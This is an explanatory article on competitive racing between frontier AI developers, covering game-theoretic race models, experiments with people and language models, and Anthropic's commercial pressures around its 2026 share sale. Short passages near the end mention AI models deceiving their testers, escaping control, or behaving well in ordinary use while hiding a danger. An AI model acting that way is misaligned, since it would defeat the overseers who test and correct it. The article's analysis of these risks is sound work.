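# Racing between AI developers, commercial pressure, and the time that governance needs

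## What is the race between AI developers, and what does it threaten?

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each tries to build the next one before its rivals do. Writers on AI governance call it "race dynamics" when developers speed up, or spend less on safety, because they expect their rivals to do so. A developer may dislike the pace but keep to it because it believes that slowing down alone would give a rival the lead without reducing the danger.

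A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In late 2026 the American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are trying to catch up. Several Chinese companies also compete with them, of which DeepSeek is the best known abroad. According to Stanford's AI Index, academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, cites this count.

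*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual advantages of being first: a company can keep its methods secret or patent them, win customers who will later find it costly to switch, and secure chips, data and researchers while these are scarce. Large sums are at stake. In April, Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that Anthropic's valuation had reached $800 billion, level with OpenAI's. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, concedes that the company buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. A rival's AI could also take business from Google's search and Meta's social media. Some developers also want the lead for the influence it brings. OpenAI's 2018 Charter says that a company has to be at the cutting edge to affect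 how AI changes society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough.

The advantage of being first may be smaller than developers think. Askell and her co-authors concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the leader's research, watch how the market responds and wait for regulations to settle. They also doubt that the race has an end. Developers may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, which still rewards speed as long as the gaps between them are narrow and no leader has become impossible to catch. The argument depends on at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they present it as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, not as a prediction.

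### Why hurrying wins

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either be careful, which takes longer, or hurry. The numbers below rank the outcomes, with A's payoff first and higher numbers better.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by hurrying. A does better by hurrying in both cases, and so does B, so they both hurry and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting. It happens even though neither A nor B is reckless or wicked, and trust would not prevent it. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful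 is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and hurrying is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is exactly 1 more whatever *p* is.

A dispute in early 2026 gives some idea of what happens in the off-diagonal cells, where one developer holds back and the other does not, though it was over the use of AI rather than the speed of building it. Anthropic refused the Trump administration unfettered access to its models for military purposes. According to Desmarais, the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal staff to stop using Claude, while OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War. Some users then boycotted ChatGPT and switched to Claude. Anthropic thus lost a large customer to its rival but gained some smaller ones for having held back, a messier payoff than the table shows.

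The table also leaves out the thing that most worries people about AI, which is that a badly made system might harm everyone, its maker included. Put that in. Say that if even one developer hurries there is a 20% chance of a disaster which costs each of them 10, wherever it starts. That takes 2 off every payoff except the one where both are careful:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
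| **A hurries** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B is careful, A now does better by being careful too (3 against 2). If B hurries, A still does better by hurrying (0 against −1), because the danger is there either way and being careful would also lose A the market. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a Stag Hunt. It has two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on whether they trust each other to be careful, which made no difference in the first table. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 4*p* − 1 to A and haste is worth 2*p*, so A will be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful.

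A shared danger does not always turn the race into an assurance game. If disaster threatens only when both developers hurry, and the other payoffs stay as they were in the first table, A does better to take care when B hurries (1 against 0) and to hurry when B takes care (4 against 3). Each wants the other to be the one who holds back. In such games, as Askell and colleagues note, more trust makes a player less inclined to cooperate. But if a second hurried project doubled the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.

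Beliefs about the danger matter as much as the facts, and one sceptic is enough to make both developers hurry. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary is still playing the game in the first table, so it will hurry. A rival that takes the danger seriously, and knows its competitor doesn't, has to set *p* near zero, so it hurries too. Askell and colleagues make much the same point without the numbers: when less cautious companies see little risk in cutting corners, cautious ones come to expect that others won't match their restraint.

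The paper proposes changing both the payoffs and what companies expect of each other. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, when they see more benefit in all being careful and more harm in all rushing, and when a company would lose less by being the only careful one and gain less by being the only one to rush. Law can change several of these conditions at once. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, and the paper's most plausible explanation for the absence of a general race to the bottom on drug safety is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. Repeated interaction also helps, because a company that breaks its word can expect retaliation later. But if progress were fast enough, a footnote adds, the contest might come closer to a single round, with little chance to punish anyone. The paper also acknowledges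 that a two-by-two table leaves out some complications. Companies can be careful to different degrees, may underinvest in safety without meaning to, and may be unable to tell whether their rivals have kept their word.

### The worry before 2026

The 2026 calls for a slowdown had a long history behind them, much of it inside OpenAI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter voiced concern that the late stages of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success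 in the next two years".

In the terms of the tables, the promise is meant to make losing less terrible. A developer that expects help from its rival has less reason to cut corners to beat it. The weakness is that OpenAI would have had to decide for itself that another project shared the right values, was cautious enough and was likely to succeed, just when admitting any of this would hurt it most.

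The 2019 paper, whose three authors all listed OpenAI addresses, cited the promise as an example of a step that companies could take against a harmful race. It drew on earlier formal models of AI races, but its main contribution was to describe responsible development as a collective action problem that an industry might solve. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

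The principles that Altman published on 26 April 2026 do not include the Charter's commitment to step aside. OpenAI says in them that it expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais read this as the end of the commitment. That may go slightly too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 and the newer text does not repeal it. But OpenAI would probably have repeated the commitment if it meant to rely on it.

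### What takes the time

In deliberate governance, a society gathers evidence, hears from the people affected, decides on rules, and staffs the institutions that enforce them, instead of improvising rules and institutions after something has gone wrong. Each step takes time, and more money shortens some of them only a little.

Gathering evidence is slow because many effects appear only after large numbers of people have used a system for some time. For example, a study of how six months with an AI tutor affects schoolchildren takes at least six months. Consulting those affected means giving notice, publishing a draft and waiting while organizations such as hospitals and trade unions work out what the proposal would change for them. Legislatures have to fit decisions around other business and elections, and their committees and amendments exist partly to catch mistakes. A new regulator has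 to hire people who can judge a technical evaluation, and it competes for them with the companies it will oversee. Enforcement also takes time, because firms have to comply, inspectors have to find those that haven't, and courts have to settle what the rule means. Some of these steps can overlap, and a frightened parliament can pass a law in days, but it usually does so without gathering evidence or consulting those affected.

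Developers do not deny any of this. Altman himself writes that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time".

An older argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma, holds that the time governance needs may never come at a good moment. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early on, when society could still control a technology, people know too little about its harms to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around the technology.

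Collingridge did not intend his dilemma as a reason for despair, though readers often take it that way. His remedy relied mainly on making decisions easy to reverse, rather than on better forecasting. He recommended keeping several technical options open, using small units, keeping fixed costs low and making sure errors show up quickly. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure, which he found in nuclear power and the space shuttle. The data centres that train frontier models fit that description rather well.

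According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also thought that competition between firms or states narrows the range of options and makes the people in charge less critical. Once everyone takes a particular technology to be the future, they compete to perfect it and stop looking for alternatives. If he was right, a race worsens the dilemma by shortening the period in which the technology is easy to control.

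*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, draws on forty years of environmental and safety regulation to argue that the dilemma is real but can often be overcome. Societies managed to clean up cars even after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Civil aviation and nuclear power posed risks that nobody could fully calculate in advance, but the article counts both as successes. Engineers could build in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the systems. Frontier AI shares one of these advantages, because few companies can train the largest models, but it lacks others. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest things to manage, a description that fits general-purpose models well. It adds that catching up late, as regulators did with pollution,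 works only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. People who fear a catastrophe from AI doubt that this condition will hold.

### Three harms that people run together

Complaints about the race tend to mix three harms. They need different evidence, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Racing can reduce safety work inside a company. A developer may cut testing short, move researchers to the product team or ship a model with a known fault. Askell and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom, which in their worst case continues until winning is barely worthwhile. One could check whether this is happening by looking at budgets, staffing and the days allowed for tests.

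Racing could also do harm outside the company by leaving institutions less time to respond, even if every developer doubled its spending on safety. A model might work exactly as its maker intended and still change hiring, schooling or warfare before any parliament had held a hearing on it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the problem as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and other institutions can do to understand and restrain them. The gap widens if the first term grows faster than the second. They caution that neither term has an agreed measure, that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. It is therefore easier to show that law lags behind technology than to show that the delay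 does damage.

The remaining harm is to the rules, when those who profit from speed influence them in their own favor. A monopolist can lobby too, but a race supplies a good argument (if we are held back, our rival wins) and gives more companies a reason to pay for lobbyists to make it. Lobbying can make rules stricter as well as weaker. Just Security's essay suggests that large companies that ask for regulation do so partly in the hope that friendly rules will secure their own position and raise their competitors' costs. A strict licensing law could therefore increase safety work and pass after full public hearings, yet still mainly benefit the companies that helped draft it.

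## Why would companies that fear the danger still race?

In the tables above, two developers who both feared a disaster could still rush. Each had one rival and two choices, but real companies have several rivals and can vary how much care they take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) accounts for both of these differences in a short model that economists writing about AI still cite.

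### Cutting precautions to finish first

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

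Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. With *n* teams, each then chooses the safety level

*s* = µ / (*en*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing its own level while the others kept theirs.

With two teams and µ and *e* both equal to 1, the formula gives a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team cut its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by a percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a percentage point of risk, so it would also lose 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level. If both teams had started at full safety, the same cut would have gained 0.01 and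 lost only 0.005, so they would have started cutting.

More teams make this worse because each is less likely to win, and a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams, the loss from that first cut is 0.002, and the teams keep cutting until the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Knowledge changes the result too. If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is ∆/*e*, where ∆ is its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.3. If it took more care than that, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping most of its own precautions and still have some chance of success. Putting µ = 1 into the formulas gives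 these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Disaster is always least likely when teams don't know how capable any of them is, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows the race is close has a reason to cut corners that an ignorant team lacks. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because the best of five is more likely to be capable enough to win without taking the risk. When capability hardly matters, teams take no precautions.

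The teams in this model race because they care who wins, even though each knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. At zero enmity, all of them would choose full safety. Companies could lower the stakes by promising in advance to share extreme profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, in theory such a promise can often secure full safety and raise every firm's expected payoff, provided that the companies make it before a clear leader has emerged.

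The result about information depends on each team choosing only once and the first AI determining the outcome. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that teams in such a game cannot watch a rival stop and then stop too. In their own model firms can do this, and seeing the rival helps. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

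### When even winning is a bad bet

In Armstrong's model, the worst payoff a team can get is 0, which it receives in a disaster, so winning never has a negative expected value. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that keep racing even though, on average, reaching AGI would leave them worse off than if nobody had built it.

In the economists' model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total, the industry spends more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it comes. In its summary, UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, attributes this to firms trying to outpace one another. Going by Armstrong's arithmetic, firms may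 also race because their safety work protects people only if they win.

There is also a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In a larger market the expected value is negative, but firms still race "because other firms are racing", Dziuda told the school. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Racing can be rational even for a firm that fears the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two evenly matched firms are deciding whether to race. AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it if doom is avoided, doom is worth −200 to everyone, and the chance of doom is 50% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200, or −50, and losing is worth −0.5 × 200, or −100. If its rival is racing, a firm that joins wins half the time and can expect −75, while a firm that stays out can expect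 −100, so joining is the better choice.

More generally, let *p* be the firm's chance of winning, *d* the chance of doom, *V* the prize and *D* the loss from doom. Joining is worth *p*(1 − *d*)*V* − *dD* and staying out is worth −*dD*. The difference is *p*(1 − *d*)*V*, which is positive unless doom is certain. *D* cancels because the chance of doom is the same either way, so making *D* ten times larger would not change the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the winner gains a large advantage, and uses it to argue against the common intuition that a terrible enough downside must eventually deter people. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, students who have just grasped the case for existential risk often ask "Why are we still building this?" One answer is that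 the size of the catastrophe does not affect a firm's decision to join the race in this model.

A firm can ignore the danger when deciding whether to race only if staying out would leave the danger unchanged. In the example, the firm would stay out if doing so cut the chance of doom from 50% to below 37.5%. One of two leading developers might well have that much influence, but a sixth company joining five others probably would not. A firm that believes it is more careful than its rivals has more reason to join. If it thought that its own AGI would carry only a 30% chance of doom, against 50% for its rival's, its expected loss from joining would be 45 instead of 75. OpenAI's old argument that a company must be at the cutting edge to influence what happens is similar.

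Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors offer their result as an explanation of why the heads of AI companies warn the public about AI while investing billions in it. The companies may want regulation for the same reason, since a rule for everyone would relieve the pressure to race. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Fudenberg and Koh quote, both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too, which fits this explanation. Their statements don't prove that the model describes them, because a chief executive who privately thought the danger was small could have given the same answer without giving anything up.

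### A race in months and percentages

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster a race goes than the companies themselves would like. The calculation covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

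Besides ordinary impatience, two things push a developer to hurry. The first is a prize for commercial leadership, which is more likely to go to whoever arrives early. Gan sets each month of lead to multiply a developer's odds against a rival by *e*<sup>κ</sup>, with κ = 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other then wins 55% of the time instead of a third. The second is that a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three, so each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for the industry.

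The danger itself takes the form of a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *dF*/*dt*] *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>

Here *F* is capability, which runs from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period. The term with *h* is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and the term with *k* is the danger of training a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with time. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore lets developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes them to the danger of each level for longer. Delay is worthwhile when the extra knowledge reduces the total danger by more than the longer exposure adds to it.

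Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay, taken by everyone, lowers the total hazard. A developer deciding alone counts only a third of *V*, because two thirds of the hazard comes from its rivals' speed. The month costs it 0.25% in waiting for its money and 2.5% in worse odds of the prize. It will accept the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be about 8.3%. Under a common rule, one limit that binds every developer at once, nobody loses ground to anybody. All of *V* counts, the only cost is the 0.25%, and the industry would accept delays that save one thirty-third as much hazard. For *N* developers and a discount rate *r*, the conditions are

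racing: *V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

common rule: *V* ≥ *r*

where π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, which Gan sets at one half. The results are as follows.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
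| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in this table is the one the developers would choose for their joint benefit, ignoring the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else. Even so, they would almost stop capability research. If one of them did so alone, its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

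More spending on safety does not stop the race either. If every developer had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers would spend all of the remaining 75% on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%. A common rule with the same safety spending would lower it to 4.1%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six American technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Accord could lower the risk, but developers would have the same reason to hurry because it sets no limit on speed.

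Publishing everything would remove that reason. If every developer released its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and each would be fully exposed to the shared danger that its research increased. All of them would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The effect of full publication contrasts with Armstrong's result, in which more information raised the risk. Armstrong's teams learn how close their rivals are without gaining any of their rivals' capability, so the information only makes them compete harder.

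The first row of the table contains Gan's inputs rather than findings. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the research share of 50% is an assumption. Gan then chose κ so that racing developers would pick that share. Impatience and the shared hazard could explain a threshold of only 0.75%, so the contest had to account for the other 7.5 percentage points, as Gan acknowledges. If racing developers spent 25% on research instead, the same method would give a weaker contest and a 66% chance of catastrophe. If the contest were half as decisive as Gan supposes, they would spend 8% on research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

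The share of the added risk that Gan attributes to the contest also depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize no longer depends on speed, but each developer still counts only a third of the hazard it causes, 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule closes. If developers first count all the hazard they cause, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The average of the two is 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

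No value of κ makes developers settle on 50% if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, which gives developers an extra reason to get through it quickly, and a developer whose rivals chose 50% would do better either at full speed or close to zero. If κ is kept at 0.075, developers race at full speed. No value of κ works either if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the shared hazard would push developers past 50% even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan report median estimates below that threshold, at 5% to 10%, but these don't assume a takeoff at full speed and so should be lower than the full-speed figure used in the model.

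The 69-month figure also depends on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. By the end they would have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, and only because of this growth is 0.06% of it enough to get them there. Investors seem unlikely to pay for that growth if companies used almost none of the computing power to build better models. Gan's developers also earn nothing from customers along the way, so a large part of ordinary commercial pressure is missing.

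Racing remains much more dangerous than the common rule in nearly all of these variations. With takeoff periods from 9 to 36 months and κ held fixed, the chance of catastrophe is 66% to 79% under racing and 4% to 10% under the common rule. But the gap between 75% and 6% is not an estimate of what a slowdown would achieve, because the 75% is not itself an estimate.

### People and language models in the same game

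Formal models assume players who calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put real people in a small race. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company developing a technology against one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or both won 50 if they tied.

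A winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. The chance of this setback was the fraction of Unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. A loser kept the small payments from each round and faced no setback.

If players each pick one move and keep to it, the maximum determines what kind of game they face. Two players who always play Safe can expect 59 points each over nine rounds. A player who is always Unsafe against a Safe rival can expect about 109 if the maximum is 10%, 49 if it is 60% and 12 if it is 90%. Against a rival who is always Unsafe, playing Safe earns only about 5, less than playing Unsafe earns at any of the three levels. The game therefore resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma when the maximum is 10%, but at 60% or 90% it resembles the assurance game, in which Safe is the better choice only if the rival also plays Safe.

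Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that people would play Safe more often at 90% risk than at 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and players often chose Unsafe at every level of risk. The first null result is less strange if we view both versions as assurance games, in which a player's guess about the rival matters more than the exact level of risk.

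In unplanned analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that a rival's last move best predicted a player's next one. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that the participant would switch to Unsafe. These analyses also found that people who started with Unsafe tended to play it more later.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Because each move depends on all the moves before it, these associations also do not show that one move caused the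 next. The experiment gives good support to the idea that players copy a rival's risk-taking, and some support to the idea that players who fall behind take risks out of desperation.

Fernández Domingos and Han later worked with Pham, Dao-Sy and others to test seven language models in the same race, with two to five players (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). They first checked whether the models understood the game by asking 41 short questions about its rules, payoffs and current state. A model could recite the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate what a move was worth. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or relabelling the answers could change its later choices, even though the game was the same. Models that chose Unsafe at similar rates reacted quite differently to risk, to a rival's moves and to being ahead. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of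 players.

That last result doesn't contradict the models in which more firms mean more risk, because those models describe players who calculate the payoffs correctly, and the players in this study miscalculated them. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the language models, prompts and settings they tested. The study is probably more informative about using language models as stand-ins for people than about AI companies.

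In the human experiment, people with nothing at stake in AI and no unusual taste for risk readily took risks after a stranger did, so matching a reckless rival does not require greed or a special corporate culture. But the experiment cannot show how strongly a company would react, since a company decides over months, through committees and lawyers, with regulators and customers watching. It also cannot show that competition made people act less safely, because nobody played alone for comparison. And the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the races that worry people most, it would hit everyone.

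### Danger that falls on the maker

The best objection to all these models rests on that difference. Companies lose money when their products fail. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong's paper, argued that teams will have an incentive to be safe in at least some respects if they want their AI to work in the real world. A bank will not put an AI agent in charge of payments if the agent sometimes sends money to the wrong account. If the bank can choose among several suppliers, an unreliable one loses the contract to a better one, so competition gives all of them a reason to spend more on reliability. Precautions in such a market help a team win as well as slowing it down, while Armstrong's model includes only the slowdown.

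Arms races offer a similar case. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions an argument that states have seldom used biological weapons, despite a weak treaty against them, because the weapons are fairly likely to infect the user. When a danger threatens whoever takes the risk, rivals may hold back even if they don't trust each other.

The objection holds for failures that customers notice and can trace to a supplier. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that would ruin every company together. Customers couldn't punish the company responsible afterwards, and beforehand a supplier that has worked hard to prevent the catastrophe looks much like one that hasn't. Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much the risk depends on who bears the danger. Racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe when each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds. If each counted all of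 it, the chance would fall to 33%, and most of the remaining risk would come from the contest for the prize.

A company under competitive pressure could spend more on safety every year and still neglect the worst risks. Most of its budget would go to preventing wrong answers, leaks of customer data and offensive output, which cost it sales, and less to finding out whether a model could deceive its testers or help somebody make a weapon. So a rising safety budget doesn't by itself refute the race models, and neither does a product that gets more reliable with each release.

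The neglect of work to prevent catastrophe is less serious the more that work overlaps with what customers want. Teaching a model to follow instructions faithfully pleases customers and may also make it less likely to escape control. If the failures that lead to catastrophe first appear as small faults in ordinary use, companies will find and fix many of them for commercial reasons alone. But if a dangerous model could behave well for years in ordinary use, customers would have nothing to complain about, and companies would have no competitive reason to look for the danger.

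## How does commercial pressure change what a developer does about safety?

In the models, companies race for a prize at the end. Real companies also have to pay suppliers this year, answer to shareholders, and launch products before their customers switch to a rival. These pressures are easiest to see at Anthropic, because it had to publish its accounts, main contracts and voting rules before it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. OpenAI is still private and discloses much less.

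### Bills that only growth can pay

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), the largest ever, and another $26 billion in a private share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Nine days later, Nolan (2026) put its value closer to $1 trillion in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

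Anthropic needs the money for computing power. In an amendment to its prospectus on 10 November, it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The table combines figures from Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Each yearly average is the total divided by the number of years it covers.

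| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. From late 2027, its commitments for computing alone will average about 70% more than that each year. Its revenue may well grow enough to cover them, since it grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Anthropic also held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. So it is not short of money now, but it can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing or keeps finding investors.

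Anthropic could avoid some of this spending. About $213.8 billion of the total as it stood on 2 November depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). From March, Anthropic can also end a deal with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion on 90 days' notice. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much harder to leave. Anthropic must pay those companies a combined minimum of $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if the supplier commits a serious breach. In a draft prospectus seen by Reuters, Anthropic wrote, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference", as CNA reported in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

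Anthropic could pause training without paying for idle machines, because it runs its computing as a single pool and says that customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026 it spent less than a third of its computing bill on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It took in almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. When demand outran its long-term contracts in the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of extra computing at short notice and a much higher price. The company said this purchase was the main reason an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).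 A pause in training during those months would have freed machines, so Anthropic could have rented fewer at the higher price.

Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, mentions a cynical version of this argument, in which Anthropic favours a slower pace because it would spend less on computing and show better results. That could be true for a few months, but Anthropic could lose sales once a rival has a better model. Usage-based sales made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and customers who pay by use can take their next job elsewhere. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the commentator thezvi, blames the slower growth of the third quarter partly on models that users disliked at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Anthropic and OpenAI together take 86% of what American businesses spend on access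 to language models through programming interfaces, by an estimate from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, so much of what one loses will go to the other.

The same commentator reads Anthropic as also telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", meaning that its AI systems take over building better ones. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on this process, known as recursive self-improvement. A company can sincerely fear the process and still include it in its business plan, as the economists' models would predict, but it will find that plan harder to abandon once it has sold shares on that basis.

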